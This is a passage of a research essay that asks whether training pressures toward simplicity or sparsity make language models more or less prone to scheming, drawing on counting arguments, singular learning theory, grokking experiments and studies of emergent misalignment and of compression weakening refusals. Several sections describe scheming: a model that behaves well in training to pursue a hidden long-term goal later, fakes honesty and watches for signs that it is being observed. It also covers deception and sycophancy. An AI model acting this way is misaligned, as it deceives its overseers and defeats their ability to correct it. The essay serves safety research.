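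The post suggests that training for readability might push a model towards the kind of program that Hubinger and colleagues worry about. Human programmers favour short programs because these are easy to write and check, and short programs often rely on explicit search for a simple objective. On this view, ordinary training would produce something messier and perhaps safer.

The post also warns that a readable mechanism may still behave unpredictably. One of its examples is a rule for whole numbers: halve the number if it is even, and otherwise triple it and add one. Starting from 26, the rule reaches 1 in 10 steps, but from 27 it takes 111 steps and climbs as high as 9,232. The rule is easy to understand, but nobody has proved that it always reaches 1.

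### Why many goals could lead to scheming

The most serious version of the worry is *scheming*, in which a model behaves well in training so that it can gain power or pursue other goals later. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate it with a robot on a small grid. Its developers want it to go to corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. It will make five trips, and the developers can modify it only after the first two. If it goes to B on the first trip, they will change its goal, and it will reach B only once. If it goes to A on the first two trips, it can then go to B on the other three, which serves its own goal better.

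This requires the robot to have a goal that extends beyond the current trip, to know what its developers are selecting for, and to expect the threat of modification to end. But the reasoning doesn't depend on what is at B, so a robot with almost any long-term goal would have the same reason to go to A during training.

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) explains how a preference for simplicity could favour schemers, which behave well as a strategy for pursuing other goals. To get a model that behaves well because it has the intended goal, training has to produce that particular goal. But a huge range of long-term goals could lead a model to behave well strategically, and one of them may be very simple.

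Carlsmith also distinguishes between several meanings of "simple" that people often confuse. One is the length of the model's algorithm when rewritten as an ordinary computer program, which depends on the programming language. Another is the number of the network's parameters that the algorithm uses. Carlsmith finds this meaning the most useful, because an algorithm that uses fewer parameters leaves more for other tasks, which could lead training to favour it. People also sometimes call an outcome simple just because they think it is likely. It would then be circular to argue that schemers are likely because they are simple.

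### How much a simple goal would save

Even if schemers can have simpler goals, those goals may save only a tiny fraction of a model's parameters. Carlsmith estimates an upper limit by supposing that a model with a trillion parameters uses 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept would then take about a million parameters, so a schemer that did without the concept of honesty would save at most a millionth of the total.

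Even a schemer needs a concept of honesty to behave honestly in training. The relevant saving is therefore in specifying which of the model's existing concepts is its goal. If the concepts were in a numbered list, the goal could be written as "pursue item 12,634". If that were the intended goal, specifying it would take about 14 bits. A goal that would motivate scheming would take at most 7 bits if it were among the first 100 items, so choosing it would save about 7 bits. Even with 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a million billion, no number would need more than 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, the largest saving would be 50 parameters, or one part in 20 billion of a trillion-parameter model.

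Carlsmith doubts that models store goals like this. It is also unclear why a more complex concept would be harder to point to as a goal. Pleasure is arguably a simpler concept than *wabi-sabi*, a Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty, but someone who understands both may not need a more complicated brain to pursue *wabi-sabi*.

The argument also implies that very strong selection for simple goals could give a model a goal unrelated to its training. If "maximise hydrogen" were the simplest possible long-term goal, a model could end up with that goal even if every training task was about collecting gold coins. Carlsmith finds this implausible. One could answer that concepts which matter in training become easier to turn into goals, but this would also make the intended goal easier to acquire, since few things matter more in training.

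### What scheming would cost

A schemer also has to do reasoning that an honest model can skip. It has to work out that good behaviour serves its goal, and keep checking whether it is safe to stop. If it tries to sabotage anything, it has to avoid getting caught. Carlsmith compares this with an innocent person and a murderer describing the same evening. The innocent person can remember it, while the murderer has to invent a story and keep it consistent.

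By his rough estimate, ten steps of reasoning about whether to behave well would take about 0.1% of the computation available in a network that performs at most 10,000 steps in sequence for each input. He generously estimates that a simpler goal would save a millionth of the parameters, or 0.0001%. He thinks the reasoning probably uses a larger share than the simpler goal saves.

The comparison treats 1% of a model's computation as worth about as much as 1% of its parameters, and there is no good reason to think this is accurate. It also assumes that the model repeats its reasoning for every input and can't do other useful work at the same time. A model that writes thousands of words before answering could write down its decision once and refer back to it, although people might read what it wrote. Carlsmith accepts that the calculation is hazy and that both effects could be too small to affect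 the result of training. Stopping training slightly earlier might have a larger effect.

He concludes that simplicity slightly favours schemers, that the extra reasoning scheming requires probably outweighs this, and that neither argument is very strong. He gives more weight to a looser argument that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still do well in training, so people should take the possibility seriously until someone explains why training would avoid it.

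### Can one count the schemers?

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject that looser thought as well as the stricter claim that schemers are likely because there are more of them. They apply the same counting reasoning to a network trained on 992 examples of four-digit addition. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers, and the examples cover almost none of them. Of all the functions that fit the examples, only a tiny fraction give correct answers to most other sums. If the number of possible functions determined what the network learned, it should have failed on new sums, but it learned to add.

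Ordinary training avoids bad solutions even though networks can represent them and they exist close by. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained networks to fail on new data. The networks classified their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on the new data. Belrose and Pope conclude that people shouldn't treat every possible outcome as equally likely, and put the chance that scheming emerges by itself at perhaps 0.1% or less.

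They make a similar objection to the simplicity argument. A network could memorise its training examples and answer 0 to every other sum. That seems simpler than adding, yet networks learn to add.

Hubinger replied that this reasoning should count the ways of implementing each function, rather than the functions themselves. Suppose a program has exactly 100 bits. If a rule for addition takes 20 bits, the other 80 can hold anything, such as meaningless comments, so 2⁸⁰ programs implement the rule. A table of memorised answers that takes 60 bits leaves only 40 free, so only 2⁴⁰ programs contain it. Counting implementations therefore predicts that the network will learn to add. The answer-0 objection also fails, because a memorising network still has to store the table.

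Schemers can still outnumber honest models when counted this way. Suppose both need the same knowledge and reasoning ability, and only their goals differ. The intended goal takes 30 bits to specify. Making a model care about the long run takes 20 bits, and specifying what it cares about takes another 15. Any particular schemer's goal then takes 35 bits, which makes that schemer more complex than the honest model. But every setting of those 15 bits gives a schemer, so only the first 20 bits have to be fixed. Of all the 100-bit programs, 2⁸⁰ are schemers and 2⁷⁰ have the intended goal, a ratio of about 1,000 to 1. If caring about the long run took 35 bits instead of 20, honest models would outnumber schemers by 32 to 1.

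Hubinger's reply shows that networks' success at addition doesn't refute every counting argument. It doesn't show that scheming is likely, because nobody knows the real values of the numbers it uses. Belrose and Pope also objected that training adjusts the weights of a network with a fixed size and running time, rather than choosing among programs. Hubinger accepts that program length is in some ways a bad model of neural networks, but he used it to check the logic.

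Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, commented that the counting and simplicity arguments are two forms of the same argument, because a shorter specification leaves more bits free. The two are therefore not independent evidence, and both depend on what one chooses to count.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates the problem with Bertrand's paradox. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle, with its corners on the edge, and the puzzle is to find the chance that a random straight line across the circle is longer than a side of the triangle. The chance is 1/3 if one picks the line's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the line through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the line's midpoint at random within the circle. The puzzle has no answer until someone says how the line is chosen, and the post argues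 that the same is true of questions about a "random" goal.

A commenter replied that friendly goals would be rare under almost any way of choosing goals, unless someone deliberately built them in. The post's author answered that, of all the possible DNA sequences that would produce something as intelligent as a mouse, probably very few would give it legs, yet evolution has produced legs many times. The outcome depends on how the process selects. The author still thinks counting possibilities provides some evidence, but that this evidence gets weaker the less the count reflects how developers train models.

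### When training prefers a less accurate solution

A schemer and an honest model may behave identically in training. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) consider a seemingly easier case, where the training data do distinguish the intended behaviour from everything else. They imagine developers writing a constitution and thousands of pages of specifications that one way of behaving satisfies better than any other. They argue that training might still produce a simpler rule that follows the specifications most of the time.

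The argument comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed. The theory measures the complexity of a solution by its *local learning coefficient*, λ. (This is unrelated to the λ that sets the strength of a penalty.) The coefficient depends on how much the weights can vary before the loss rises noticeably. If V(ε) is the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within a small amount ε of the solution's, then, roughly:

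V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

For a single weight w that contributes w² to the loss, the range of acceptable values has a width proportional to √ε, so λ is ½. If it contributes w⁴, the bottom of the curve is flatter and λ is ¼. A weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to λ. The coefficient λ is therefore roughly half the number of *effective* parameters, and it can be low even for a network with a billion nonzero weights.

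The theory describes Bayesian inference, which considers all possible weight settings and gives each one a probability based on how well it fits the data. After n examples, the settings that remain plausible around a solution are those within about 1/n of its loss, and their volume is proportional to n^(−λ). The total probability of a solution with average loss ℓ is then roughly proportional to:

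e^(−nℓ) · n^(−λ)

The first factor rewards accuracy and the second rewards simplicity. Now compare a simple solution with one that is more accurate but more complex. Δλ is the complex solution's coefficient minus the simple one's, which is positive. Δℓ is the complex solution's loss minus the simple one's, which is negative. The simple solution is more probable as long as:

n / log n < Δλ / (−Δℓ)

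Suppose Δλ is 50 and the complex solution's loss is lower by 0.01 per example. The right-hand side is then 5,000, so the simple solution is favoured until there are about 54,500 examples. The table shows how much each solution gains, in natural log odds.

| Training examples | Complex solution's gain from accuracy | Simple solution's gain from simplicity |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 461 |
| 54,500 | 545 | 545 |
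| 100,000 | 1,000 | 576 |

With enough data, the accurate solution beats the simple one, because the advantage from accuracy grows in proportion to the number of training examples, n, while the advantage from simplicity grows only with log n. If the simple solution is a shortcut that ignores a few moral distinctions, developers would need enough examples for the accuracy it loses to outweigh its simplicity.

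Gradient descent is not Bayesian inference, so the argument is only that the problem could arise. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite some evidence that the two behave alike. In an experiment on small transformers, training first approached a simple solution, with a low coefficient, and later moved to a more complex one with a higher coefficient. The simple solution worked on new problems, while the complex one had memorised its training data. In this case, the preference for simplicity, which could favour a dangerous shortcut, favoured the behaviour most people would want.

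### Adding an explicit penalty

Adding a penalty for complexity can increase the number of examples needed before training favours the intended rule over a shortcut. Suppose the intended rule has 500 more units of complexity than the shortcut, but its loss is 0.01 lower per example. Training minimises the total loss over all examples plus a penalty of 1 per unit of complexity. The shortcut's penalty is 500 lower, but its loss is 0.01 higher on each example, so training favours it until there are 50,000 examples. Doubling the penalty raises that threshold to 100,000.

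More data might not help with the penalties developers normally use. Developers usually add these to the *average* loss, so the penalty's strength relative to the loss doesn't depend on the number of examples. In that case, training favours the shortcut at any penalty above 0.00002 per unit, because 500 × 0.00002 is 0.01. A fixed limit on the number of nonzero weights doesn't loosen with more data either, so the model can't fully learn the intended rule if it doesn't fit within the limit.

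Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect that pruning a finished model, or storing its weights less precisely, would make the problem worse, because both give up some accuracy to reduce complexity. The lost accuracy may or may not be important for safety, depending on the model. A shortcut could be harmless, or even safer than the full rule if the specifications contained mistakes.

### When the honest rule is simpler

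All these arguments favour the intended behaviour if it is the simpler one. For example, the rule "report what you believe" is simpler than "report what you believe unless a lie would help and nobody would notice", which adds an exception and needs some way of telling when it applies. If the exception never comes up in training, the two rules fit the data equally well, so Δℓ is 0. The accuracy term then disappears, and the simpler rule is favoured however much data there is. In the Bayesian model, if the honest rule's coefficient were lower by 2, that rule would be favoured by 10,000², or 100 million, to one after 10,000 examples.

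Belrose and Pope give two reasons to expect a bias against scheming. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly, but a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could escape. Deep networks also tend to act like collections of shallower ones, which may be bad at long chains of reasoning. Both points are plausible for a single pass through a network, but weaker for a model that writes out long chains of reasoning and uses each step in the next.

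The intended goal can be simpler than human values. Carlsmith gives the example of collecting gold coins in the current episode. He also reports that Hubinger, in other work, considers "minimise next-token prediction error" about as simple as the simplest long-term goals, which is partly why Hubinger is less worried about scheming in models that have only learned to predict text.

However, this comparison of the two rules is too favourable to honesty in one respect, because a schemer doesn't have to store the honest rule as part of its goal. It can have a different goal and work out that honesty is useful for now. Both models then need to understand honesty, and the honest model is simpler only if its goal takes fewer bits than the schemer's goal and extra reasoning combined. A model could also learn a rule that is neither honesty nor scheming, such as "say what the person checking the answer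 will believe". That rule could be simple too, and would give the same answers as honesty wherever the checker makes no mistakes.

### What the disagreement depends on

The dispute is partly about whether a model's goals can be separated from the rest of its behaviour. In their calculations, Carlsmith and Hubinger assume a model with a fixed store of knowledge, a general ability to plan, and a replaceable goal, though Carlsmith doubts this picture. Belrose and Pope argue that such a design would be inefficient, and that a model's "goal" is just a summary of many habits that apply in different situations. If they are right, asking which goal takes the fewest bits to specify is a bad way to predict what the model will do. Simplicity pressure could still remove some of the model's habits, which could be good or bad ones.

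Another part of the disagreement is how sensitive training is to small differences in complexity. Carlsmith calls a saving of 50 parameters negligible because it is such a small part of a large model. But if each extra bit halves the probability that training finds a solution, as it would with randomly chosen programs, 50 bits change the odds by a factor of about a million billion, however large the rest of the model is. If complexity matters in training only because spare parameters are useful for other tasks, then 50 parameters in a trillion should hardly matter. Both cases assume the same saving, so a better estimate of it wouldn't settle the disagreement.

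Small increases in loss can add up in the same way. Suppose a schemer's goal lowers the learning coefficient by 25, but its extra reasoning leaves slightly less computation for the task and raises the loss by 0.0001 per example. The formula above then favours scheming up to about 3.8 million examples, and honesty after that. If the extra reasoning doesn't raise the loss at all, scheming stays favoured however much data is added. These numbers are invented, but they show why it matters whether scheming affects training performance even slightly.

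### Sparse weights and short goals

These arguments are hard to apply to sparse models, because sparsity limits the number of connections rather than the length of a goal's description. Suppose a model has one group of neurons that represents what the user wants and another that represents hydrogen. Either could become the model's goal if a few connections linked it to the part that chooses actions. A limit on nonzero weights counts each connection as one, whatever it connects, so it does little to favour either goal. The limit also covers everything the model knows. In a sparse model with 50 million nonzero weights, a goal that needed 50 fewer would reduce the total by only a millionth.

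Weight sparsity may even discourage learned search, despite its place on Hubinger and colleagues' list. A computer program can repeat an instruction 20 times by adding a few characters. In an ordinary transformer, every layer has its own weights, so repeating a step 20 times within one pass takes about 20 copies of the necessary connections. A limit on nonzero weights therefore penalises long computations as well as long descriptions. Musat's proof that small weights nearly coincide with short descriptions covers only transformers that reuse the same layer. However, a model that writes out its reasoning uses the same weights for every word, so it can repeat a step without extra connections. Hubinger and colleagues speculated that the smallest possible circuit for a task would never be a mesa-optimiser. But a comment on *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* describes a later argument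 by Hubinger that if search is the smallest circuit for some task, one can construct a task whose smallest circuit is deceptive.

Sparse attention has even less to do with the length of a goal. It limits how information moves between tokens, but a goal can be stored in the weights and affect every token without any attention edges. A penalty on edges could make it harder for a model to detect signs that people are watching, since the edges needed for this would not improve its predictions in training. The penalty could equally remove edges that the model needs to detect a rare reason for caution.

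Sparsity may be more likely to affect safety by removing exceptions to a model's general rules than by determining which goals it learns. Suppose a model needs 1,000 weights to recognise an unusual kind of dangerous request, which makes up one in 10,000 training examples. If recognising it lowers the loss on those examples by 2, the average loss falls by only 0.0002. Under a strict limit on nonzero weights, training will use those 1,000 weights for something else if that lowers the average loss by more. The model would then keep its general rule about being helpful but lose the exception for these dangerous requests.

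## Does simplicity pressure change behaviour in experiments?

The debate about which goals simplicity favours relies heavily on invented numbers. Experiments can test parts of it, though mostly in networks too small to have anything like a goal. They show that a preference for simplicity can change what a network does on new inputs, for better or worse depending on the data. The evidence about language models is less direct, because most of it comes from compressing finished models to make them cheaper to run and checking whether their behaviour has changed.

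### From memorising to adding

The cleanest case is addition on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 makes 7. A small transformer trained on some of the 12,769 possible sums first memorises the answers, so it gets every training sum right but does badly on the rest. If training continues long enough, it learns the other sums too, a delayed change called *grokking*. Weight decay, the standard penalty on large weights, makes grokking faster and more reliable.

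*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes the change to competition between a circuit that stores the training answers and one that adds. Even after every answer is right, the prediction loss keeps falling as the network becomes more confident, but greater confidence takes larger weights, which raise the penalty on squared weights. Varma and colleagues call a circuit *efficient* if it gives confident answers with small weights. Training gradually strengthens the more efficient circuit at the expense of the other.

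The adding circuit needs the same weights however many sums are in the training data, while the memorising circuit needs more for each extra sum. Suppose that, for equally confident answers, the squared weights total 1,000 in the adding circuit and 0.6 per training sum in the memorising circuit. With 5,000 sums, the memorising circuit's total is 3,000, so weight decay favours the adding circuit. With 1,000 sums, the memorising circuit's total is 600, so weight decay favours the memorising circuit. The totals are equal at about 1,670 sums.

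Varma and colleagues used a simulation to study the delay in grokking, where a network does well on new inputs only long after it has fit its training data. They gave the simulated network two tables of answers, one correct on all inputs and one correct only on the training data, and let gradient descent set the strength of each. Grokking appeared only when the fully correct table was both more efficient and slower to learn. If that table was less efficient, the network never came to rely mainly on it, and if it was just as quick to learn, the network did well on new inputs from the start.

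The researchers then tested the theory on real transformers. They trained some on random answers, which a network can only memorise. As the number of examples grew, these networks needed larger weights to reach the same confidence, while networks that had learned to add did not. Efficiency varied a lot between random starting points, and some memorising networks were more efficient than some that added.

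Varma and colleagues reversed grokking by taking networks that could already do every sum and training them further on a small subset of the same sums. If the subset was below a certain size, accuracy on the other sums fell from near-perfect to almost zero, which the researchers call *ungrokking*. The networks had seen no new or incorrect examples, but memorising had become the more efficient solution because there were so few sums to store. The researchers also trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums, slightly above the estimated threshold. At least six ended up with a mixture of the memorising and generalising circuits, and one of these got 83% of new sums right.

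As the theory predicted, changing the strength of weight decay did not move the threshold for ungrokking. Both circuits fit the training data perfectly, so the penalty doesn't have to outweigh any loss of accuracy. If a shortcut gets some training examples wrong, however, a stronger penalty can make the shortcut last longer.

These experiments are good evidence that a simplicity pressure can determine which rule a network follows. But the same penalty favoured a general rule on one dataset and removed it on another, which is a reason for caution. Varma and colleagues did not test whether a simplicity pressure can make a language model lose a safety rule. They expect circuits and efficiency to matter in realistic models too, but those models combine many circuits with a wide range of efficiencies, so there may be no sharp switch between them. Their theory is also incomplete, because networks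 sometimes grok without weight decay.

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, nearly removed the delay by changing the activation function. They used a second training process to find a function that helped networks do well on new data. For clock addition, it found one that resembled a sine wave, which should make the task easier because trained transformers add on a clock by using trigonometry. On a 27-hour clock, networks with this function learned about ten times faster than those with ReLU and hardly showed grokking. Teney and colleagues conclude that grokking comes from a mismatch between the task and the network. This is compatible with the simulation by Varma and colleagues, in which grokking disappeared once the general solution was quick to learn.

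### When the simple rule is the wrong one

In clock addition, the preferred rule was also the correct one if there was enough data. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) describes tasks designed to test what happens when a simple clue competes with better or equally good ones.

In one task, each image had a handwritten digit above a photograph. A 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a truck, so a network could classify the image from either half. Four standard image classifiers used only the digit. Replacing the photographs with random ones didn't affect their answers, but replacing the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. Yet one of the four classified 95.4% of images correctly when trained on the photographs alone.

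The digits were still the slightly better clue, but in another task the simple clue was the less accurate one. Each example was a list of 50 numbers. The sign of one number, positive or negative, gave the right label 95% of the time. Each of the other 49 gave the right label every time, but the label switched back and forth across seven bands of values. Small networks relied entirely on the simple clue and got about 95% of new examples right. When the researchers removed that clue, the same networks reached 100%. An extensive search over training settings, including the strength of weight decay, did not solve the problem.

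These tasks are artificial. The preference for the simple clue also came from ordinary training, so the experiments don't show what an added simplicity pressure would do. "Simple" here describes the boundary between the two labels, not the number of connections in the network. Still, the second task shows that networks can learn a less accurate rule because it is simpler, even when the data contain enough information for a better one. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that networks can do worse on one group than another because that group's examples are more complex for the network, even when the training data are balanced and there is no obvious shortcut.

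Teney and colleagues tested whether they could change which clue a network used. Their images again combined digits and photographs, this time with ten classes. A ReLU network relied on the digits and did no better than chance when only the photographs were informative. They then searched for an activation function that did well on images where only the photographs were informative. Networks with this function used the photographs much more, but with enough training they went back to relying mainly on the digits. The search also required examples in which only the desired clue worked. Developers who wanted to steer a model towards a particular goal might not have such examples.

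Across more than 20 datasets, Teney and colleagues found that the best amount of simplicity depended on the task. For classifying images, learned activation functions were barely better than ReLU and sometimes resembled common ones. On 16 spreadsheet-style datasets, ordinary networks usually did worse than decision trees, and the learned functions closed the gap. In such data, a small change in one number, such as the day of the week, can abruptly change the right answer, and smooth functions are bad at fitting these jumps.

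### More data can remove a shortcut or add one

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tried to predict when a network would switch from one clue to another. They trained networks to decide whether a handwritten digit was below 5, and coloured the digits so that colour alone gave the right answer 75% of the time, while shape always did. Networks trained on few images relied on colour, and those trained on more relied on shape.

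In another version, more data had the opposite effect. The researchers changed 15% of the labels, so shape predicted the label only 85% of the time. Colour was useless by itself, because green meant "below 5" in half of the images and "5 or above" in the other half. But the last column of pixels in each image contained one of 100 patterns, which indicated what the colour meant in that image. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could get every label right. With a moderate number of images, networks relied on shape. With more, they switched to the patterns, which would not help with images from a new source.

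According to the theory, a network prefers the rule that minimises the total number of bits needed to describe the rule and correct its predictions. A rule that is right 75% of the time leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty per image, so if the shape rule takes 1,900 more bits to describe than the colour rule, it is worth using after about 2,340 images. A rule that is right 85% of the time leaves 0.61 bits, so if the patterns take another 18,000 bits, they are worth using after about 29,500 images.

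Those description lengths are invented, but Marty and colleagues estimated real ones from how quickly networks learned to use each clue. They then varied the reliability of the clues and the number of patterns. The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976.

Shape is like the behaviour developers want, colour is like a crude shortcut, and the patterns are like details of the training environment that a model could exploit to score well. By the same theory, stronger simplicity pressure should delay both switches, so the model would rely on the crude shortcut for longer but also take longer to start exploiting details. Marty and colleagues did not test this, because they varied the data and kept weight decay fixed. Their networks had only two hidden layers and in practice moved gradually from one clue to the next. The researchers also suggest that pretraining makes complex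 rules available with less data, because a pretrained model has already learned much of what the rules require. If so, a language model could switch with much less data than a network trained from scratch.

### Ordinary changes and deliberate attacks

Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, varied the strength of the preference, and in larger models. They used CLIP, a family of OpenAI models that match images with text. In some versions, they replaced ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero, with a smoother curve, and then fine-tuned the models to classify small photographs. They count a model as simpler if it is less sensitive to fine detail compared with broad patterns, and smoothing made the models simpler in this sense. The table shows one model's accuracy with ReLU and with a fairly smooth curve.

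| Test | ReLU | Smoother |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test photographs | 96.01% | 96.69% |
| First variant of the test set | 90.20% | 92.30% |
| Second variant of the test set | 86.00% | 87.15% |
| Photographs altered by the PGD attack | 41.21% | 26.59% |
| Photographs altered by the MI-FGSM attack | 27.52% | 17.74% |

The simpler model was more accurate when the photographs came from a somewhat different source, but less accurate when someone altered them to cause errors. A developer who looked only at the first three rows would conclude that simplicity had made the model more reliable. One exception was a larger model, in which slight smoothing raised accuracy under the PGD attack from 33.94% to 35.51%, although more smoothing cut it to 22.43%.

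Chang and colleagues' results do not necessarily conflict with those of Xiao and colleagues, who had trained their networks specifically to resist small changes to an image. In that study, an L1 penalty mainly made the resistance much easier to prove. Chang and colleagues changed the smoothness of a model, not the number of its connections, so their results may not apply to sparse models.

### What compression does to safety training

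Developers often compress a finished language model so it can run on phones or cheaper chips. They can prune it or use *quantisation*, which stores each weight less precisely, for example in 4 bits instead of 16. Both can shorten the model's description, but only pruning is meant to make it sparser.

*The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) compared quantisation and pruning in models trained to refuse harmful requests. Both weakened refusals. The damage from quantisation usually grew smoothly, but pruning 10% or 20% of the weights could cross a threshold where refusals failed abruptly, especially in small models. The size of the effect varied considerably between models.

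The paper's explanation is that safety training depends partly on small weights, which pruning by size removes first. This resembles the worry that a limit on nonzero weights would remove a model's exceptions for rare dangerous requests before its general rules. However, the experiment removed weights because they were small, and the model had no chance to adjust. Training under such a limit would let the model move important information to other weights.

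Average scores can hide large changes. Suppose compression makes 100 of a model's 1,000 answers biased and 95 others unbiased. Almost a fifth of the answers have changed, but the number of biased ones has risen by only 5. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) describes a study in which Hua and colleagues tested 50 quantised models on 13 measures of social bias. Up to 21% of responses changed between biased and unbiased, while the overall scores moved by only −1.1% to +1.6%. Responses the model had been unsure about were 3 to 11 times as likely to change, and the effects on different demographic groups differed by up to 18.6%. The paper also concludes that pruning amplifies bias.

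The quality of a compressed model's writing may be a poor guide to its safety, as the title of *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) suggests. Refusal rates can also mislead, because a model that refuses even harmless requests will look safe on a test that contains only harmful ones. *UniComp* (2026), which compares pruning, quantisation and distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one), therefore measures unnecessary refusals as well as refusals of misuse and resistance to attempts to bypass them. Truthfulness needs its own tests, and *Pruning Weights but Not Truth* (2025) treats it as something pruning methods need to protect deliberately.

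The effect of pruning depends on which weights are removed as well as how many. *Debias-SparseGPT* (2026) modified SparseGPT, a standard pruning method, to account for bias when choosing which weights to remove. At the same sparsity, models pruned with the modified method gave fewer unsafe responses than models pruned with standard SparseGPT. This held for all three model families tested, on both a test of toxic language and a test of harmful requests.

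Pruning can even make a model safer. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) started with a model that had no safety training and gave unsafe responses 22.8% of the time, then removed about 3% of its weights to make those responses less frequent. Removing the weights in stages gave a good balance between safety and usefulness. Pruning 3% uniformly in one pass improved safety only modestly and cut the model's usefulness score from 8.07 to 2.70. The improvement therefore seems to come from finding the weights that contribute to unsafe responses, with sparsity as a by-product.

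All this is weak evidence about models that are simple from the start. Compression removes information from a network that was using it, and safety training may be easier to damage than other abilities. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) checks for this by comparing a compressed model with one that has received random changes of a similar size. It cites a paper reporting that random noise, which does not make a model simpler, also degrades safety guardrails. Pruning 10% or 20% of a finished model's weights is also very different from training a model in which 99.9% are zero, as OpenAI did. Having so many zero weights could do more harm, or training could largely compensate for it.

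### When bad behaviour spreads

Simplicity may also help explain *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples makes it misbehave on unrelated subjects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes the original case, in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code. The model then answered questions unrelated to programming in harmful ways, for example by recommending violence as a way to make money quickly.

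A model trained on bad financial advice could learn to give bad advice only about money or bad advice in general, because the examples fit both. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) found that models can learn the narrow behaviour, but that the general one is more stable and more efficient. A preference for efficient solutions, which helps small networks move from memorising sums to learning how to add, might therefore also help turn a narrow fault into a broad one.

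In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to train a model on a narrow task without causing broad misbehaviour. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with 29 learning schedules, which control how the size of the training steps changes over time. They then looked for pairs of runs in which one run had a lower training loss than the other and also behaved better on other subjects. The largest difference they found was small, and it shrank as they tested the models on more questions. In most of their experiments, including those on other models and datasets, a lower training loss came with more misalignment.

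Other researchers question how general the effect is. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how close each test prompt was to the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representations. The further a prompt was from that data, the less the fine-tuned model misbehaved, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Changing the format of the training examples while keeping their content, for instance by turning medical advice into code, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average.

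Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found that a misaligned model seemed to recover after only 40 safe examples and then to resist further harmful training. But the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones. When the researchers matched their lengths, harmful training could misalign the model again, so the apparent lasting change in the model's values was largely an effect of the data.

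Neither Zhang and colleagues nor the researchers who question the effect varied sparsity or modularity, so it is unclear whether a simplicity pressure would spread bad behaviour further, contain it or make no difference.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would train language models under different simplicity pressures and measure how often they deceive users or show *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. A search found no experiments that vary sparsity in training and measure either behaviour. The search did not cover modularity, bilinear layers or tests of a model's goals, so relevant work may exist. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, reduced sycophancy in five models without trying to make the models simpler. They split the training reward into five parts, including one for resisting pressure and one for factual correctness.

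An experiment on sparsity and sycophancy could work as follows.

1. Train dense models and models with several levels of weight sparsity on the same text. Choose their sizes so that all predict text about equally well. Otherwise a sparse model might deceive less only because it is less capable. Train several models of each kind, since results can vary greatly between random starting points.
2. Give all of them the same further training, in which users state an opinion that is always correct. "Give the true answer" and "agree with the user" then earn the same reward.
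3. Test them with users who are confidently wrong, so that the two rules give different answers.
4. Repeat the experiment with different amounts of further training, including some versions in which a few users are wrong. The work on clock addition and coloured digits suggests that the amount of data could reverse the result.

If the sparse models corrected mistaken users more often than equally capable dense ones, sparsity would have made them safer in this respect, even if nobody had looked inside them. If they agreed with mistaken users more often, sparsity would have made them less honest, even though it was meant to make them easier to inspect. Researchers could find out when the pressure affects this behaviour by applying it only before or only during the further training.

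Domingues and colleagues' benchmark could provide broader measurements. It has 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy, and measures capability, coherence and refusals separately. In their tests on eight models and 13 datasets, models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in different ways. Researchers who relied on a single score could therefore miss a case where simplicity pressure reduced sycophancy but increased deception. The benchmark compares a model before and after fine-tuning, so researchers would have to adapt it to compare models with different architectures.

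The main obstacle is the amount of compute needed to train with sparse weights, so sparse attention would be easier to test. Another easy first step would be to give the same chat training to the bilinear version of TinyLlama and to the unconverted copy that Pearce and colleagues trained for comparison, then test both for sycophancy. But TinyLlama learned most of what it knew before the conversion, so this would not show what a model learns if it is bilinear from the start.

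## Has a simpler model helped anyone find or prevent unsafe behaviour?

Even if training a model to be simple doesn't improve its behaviour, it could still make AI safer by giving people a model they can read and act on. It has done so if someone has used a simpler model to find a problem that ordinary testing missed, to repair a fault without damaging the rest of the model, or to support a guarantee about what the model will do. But if an easier method would have done the same job on a dense model, making the model simple reduced its capability without improving safety.

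Work on a few small networks comes close to showing that a simpler model can help people find or prevent unsafe behaviour. Reading a sparse network helped Soligo and colleagues repair a flawed Pong strategy, but other researchers had already found the flaw without using a sparse network. Pearce and colleagues designed an attack on a bilinear digit classifier by reading its weights. Neither system could do any harm, and it is much less clear that these methods would work on a language model that might deceive people.

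### From brackets to deception

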